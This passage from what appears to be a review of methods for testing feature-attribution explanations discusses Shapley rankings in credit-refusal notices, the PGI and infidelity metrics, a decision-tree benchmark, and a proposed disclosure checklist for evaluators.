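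They leave open how to treat interactions. In their earlier credit example, the Shapley method splits the joint effect of a short credit history and heavy use of available credit, giving each a share of 2. Recent credit inquiries, which add 2.5 to the log-odds, and late payments both rank higher, so a notice with two reasons names only those. If the figure for credit use is a mistake in the records, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than correcting either named factor.

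Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case, but it would fail where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad and both are. Correcting one would then change nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking must argue that dividing responsibility among the factors should take priority over identifying useful corrections. The law doesn't establish that priority. Shanklin and colleagues leave the other two choices, the favourable response and the combination, for future work.

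By the same standard, PGI would be a poor test of a refusal notice. It compares applicants with slightly altered copies of themselves, not with people the bank approves, and it counts changes in the prediction in either direction. Suppose someone earns 30,000 euros, owes 10,000 and has never missed a payment. The loan model outputs 0.50, and the bank refuses the loan. With min-max scaling and σ = 0.1, the prediction gaps are 0.080 for income, 0.048 for missed payments and 0.032 for debt. The ranking with the best PGI would therefore list missed payments as the second reason for the refusal, even though the applicant has never missed one.

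### The case for a single good test

Others see the disagreement as a sign that existing tests are bad and researchers should build a better one. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues checked four tests, including infidelity, against decision trees trained on pictures of circles, squares and crosses. They treated the features on the path to each prediction as the perfect explanation, and weighted them by how well each split separates the training data. No test gave these explanations a perfect score, and the best was 30 per cent away. The researchers conclude that current tests "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios" and offer their trees as a benchmark for new ones.

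The result shows that these tests can't certify that kind of explanation. But the weights describe how useful a split was across the training data, while the tests measure how changes to one image affect the output. An explanation that matches the weights perfectly need not score perfectly on the tests, so part of the 30 per cent may come from treating the weights as the correct answer.

Iselborn and colleagues designed their directed test partly to avoid the uncertainty that random sampling brings to infidelity. They argue that clinicians and regulators need explanations they can trust. A test without random draws removes one of the two causes of disagreement, but it still depends on an assumption about what the explanation means. Their test checks whether the scores have the right signs for a move towards a chosen baseline. Rawal and colleagues' AXE is based on a different assumption, that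 the named features should predict the model's output.

One well-designed test can be enough when everyone agrees on the question. The bank needs a test for refusal notices, and an engineer looking for a watermark's effect on a diagnosis needs a different one. When evaluators run many tests, however, they may pick the one whose result they like best and invent a purpose for it. Shanklin and colleagues ask evaluators to report their choices and the reasons for them. This makes the practice easier to spot, though only choosing the test before the results are known would rule it out.

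### What an evaluator would have to disclose

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Most of the items concern the attribution method, but they carry over to the test. Applied to a PGI score, they would require roughly the following:

| Checklist item | What to report for a PGI score |
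| --- | --- |
| Model and output | Whether the test measures a probability or log-odds |
| Definition of features | Whether one-hot columns count separately, and whether the ranking uses absolute scores |
| Baseline | The attribution's baseline; PGI itself has none |
| Perturbation distribution | Noise scale, feature scaling, flip probability, and whether the noise is independent |
| Sampling design | The values of k and how the test averages over them |
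| Axioms | The attribution's formal guarantees, such as completeness |
| Approximation | Number of draws, random seeds and the uncertainty of the score |
| Sanity check | Whether the attribution changes when the model's weights are random |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each |
| Known failures | For example, which features are strongly correlated |

The published PGI results for OpenXAI would fall short on at least one row, because the range of k given in the appendix doesn't seem to match the scores.

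The checklist doesn't require a control, such as a random ranking, or a statement of the claim the test is meant to check. Sarpong and Commey's credit example shows why both matter. They report an infidelity of 0.012, under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, for SHAP explanations of a tree model that predicts default from 14 features. They also disclose a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. But readers can't tell whether 0.012 is good without knowing how the features were scaled and what a random or all-zero attribution would score. And small Gaussian noise tests local sensitivity, which SHAP isn't meant to measure.
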